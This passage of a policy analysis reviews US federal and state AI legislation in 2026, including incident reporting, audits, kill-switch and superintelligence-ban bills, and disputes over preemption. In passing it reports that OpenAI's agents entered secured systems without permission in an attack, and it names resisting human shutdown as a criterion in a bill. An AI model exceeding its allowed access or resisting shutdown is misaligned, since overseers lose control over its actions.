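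A US–China channel for AI incidents was announced on 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to Axios, the two governments also agreed to a wider dialogue on AI.

Four days later Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though the accord leaves room for later regulation. Trump has called this approach "self-policing", and companies face no legal penalty for ignoring the accord.

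### How well the rankings did

Incident reporting came first, or tied for first, in every ranking that gave an order, but none of the measures adopted after the attack requires developers to report incidents. This mismatch is partly excusable for California, which already had such a requirement and could not adopt it again. With incident reporting removed from California's list, audits come next, or first, in the multiple streams ranking and under the bill-under-way rule, and California did act on audits.

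That success is weak evidence. A random pick from the six remaining binding proposals would have had a one-in-six chance of being right. If audits had scored one point lower on any of the four criteria, they would have tied with three other proposals in the multiple streams total. A strict judge could also count the result as a miss, because California adopted rules for auditors but no audit requirement.

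Incident reporting was held back at the federal level because Obernolte and Trahan had put it in the same bill as licensed audits and a freeze on state laws. Legislators could not vote for incident reporting, the popular part, on its own, so a forecaster would have done better to score whole bills than to score each proposal separately.

The forecast based on the status quo's advantage was that Congress would adopt nothing binding. That has been right so far, but it would have been right for most five-month periods in the history of AI policy. These months did not properly test punctuated equilibrium, because the House and Senate had not moved AI to a new committee by December.

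None of the voluntary rankings correctly predicted which proposal would be taken up first. Evaluators inside companies scored no better than a shutdown ability, yet Anthropic and OpenAI promised them before any other commitments were made. The number of parties who had to agree may explain this better than the scores do. Anthropic could make its pledge alone, the channel needed two governments, and the accord needed a president and six companies. The three commitments came in that order. But this pattern covers only three cases and was easy to find in hindsight, so it is a hypothesis to test in the next policy window.

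As with the state laws, these cases were not independent, since Anthropic and OpenAI made the pledges and then signed the accord.

Introducing a bill was a poor test of a proposal's strength. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were introduced on the same day, although the shutdown duty had half the survival score of incident reporting. A single member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a weak proposal can be introduced as quickly as a strong one.

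### What the federal bills would do

Most of the FRONTIER Act's content predates the July attack and comes from the Great American AI Act, the 269-page discussion draft of 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day. California's SB 53 has the same revenue threshold but no daily fine, so the federal draft was stricter than the state law it would have displaced.

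Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act three days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest set of federal AI rules yet proposed. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license the auditors. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The sponsors may have added this power between June and July, since descriptions of the draft do not mention it. If so, they could have been responding to the attack, the alarm over Mythos or comments on the draft.

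The AI Kill Switch Act would revive the shutdown requirement that Newsom vetoed in California, this time with sponsors from both parties, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with their bill to ban superintelligence. Crowell & Moring list some of the criteria in the bill's definition, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already entered secured systems without permission. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover existing models, and the drafters would have to say whether they intend that.

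According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), besides the court-ordered halt, Anthropic's draft would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from acting to suspend a model. After the export-control letter in June, the company had a direct interest in limiting such powers. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

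### Why Congress was slower

The Great American AI Act covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed part of it, so its drafters split it up to avoid this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He thought leaders could then recombine the pieces for a floor vote in December.

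Preemption caused the sharpest dispute. The June draft's three-year freeze covered state rules on how companies develop AI models but not on how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Supporters such as Representative Erin Houchin argued that fifty different state laws would help China catch up. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, welcomed serious regulation but rejected any limit on the states, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

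By mid-September the House had only one working week left before a break that lasted until after the midterms. On 16 September Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the break and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had said three days earlier that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

Trump opposed binding rules throughout. On 14 September he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". His accord with the companies two weeks later let Republicans say that Washington had responded without passing a law.

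Preemption cannot be the whole explanation, because none of the eleven Science Committee bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, although they had cleared committee and dealt mainly with subjects such as research and training. The contested preemption clause was in the part on frontier models. The Speaker's control of the schedule and the approaching election probably mattered more that autumn, and preemption would have become the main obstacle only if the Speaker had allowed a vote.

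Liccardo thought disclosure, transparency and outside audits could advance quickly because, he said, large developers and safety advocates both already supported them.

### The FRONTIER Act after the midterms

The election changed what Trahan needed from her Republican partner. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. States could still pass stricter laws, which would remove most of the unions' objection but also most of what companies hoped to gain from the bill. The new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

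Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte's support. Democrats will be able to pass the bill in the House on their own from January, but they will still face a Senate filibuster and a possible veto. Trahan has removed the old preemption clause, which makes the bill easier to pass in the House but makes a filibuster or veto harder to overcome.

The December floor vote that Obernolte hoped for now looks unlikely. AP reported on 4 December that members had not agreed on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws. If the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act do not pass before this Congress ends, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. The political opportunity created by the election will still exist then, and a law passed in 2027 could change the order of the binding measures.

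The sponsors will also have more competition. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to promptly report any loss of control over their AI agents. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar are revising a 2023 bill, and drafts reportedly make companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models cause. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, won a House seat in November. He wants federal safety standards, with independent organizations checking compliance and fines for companies that break them.
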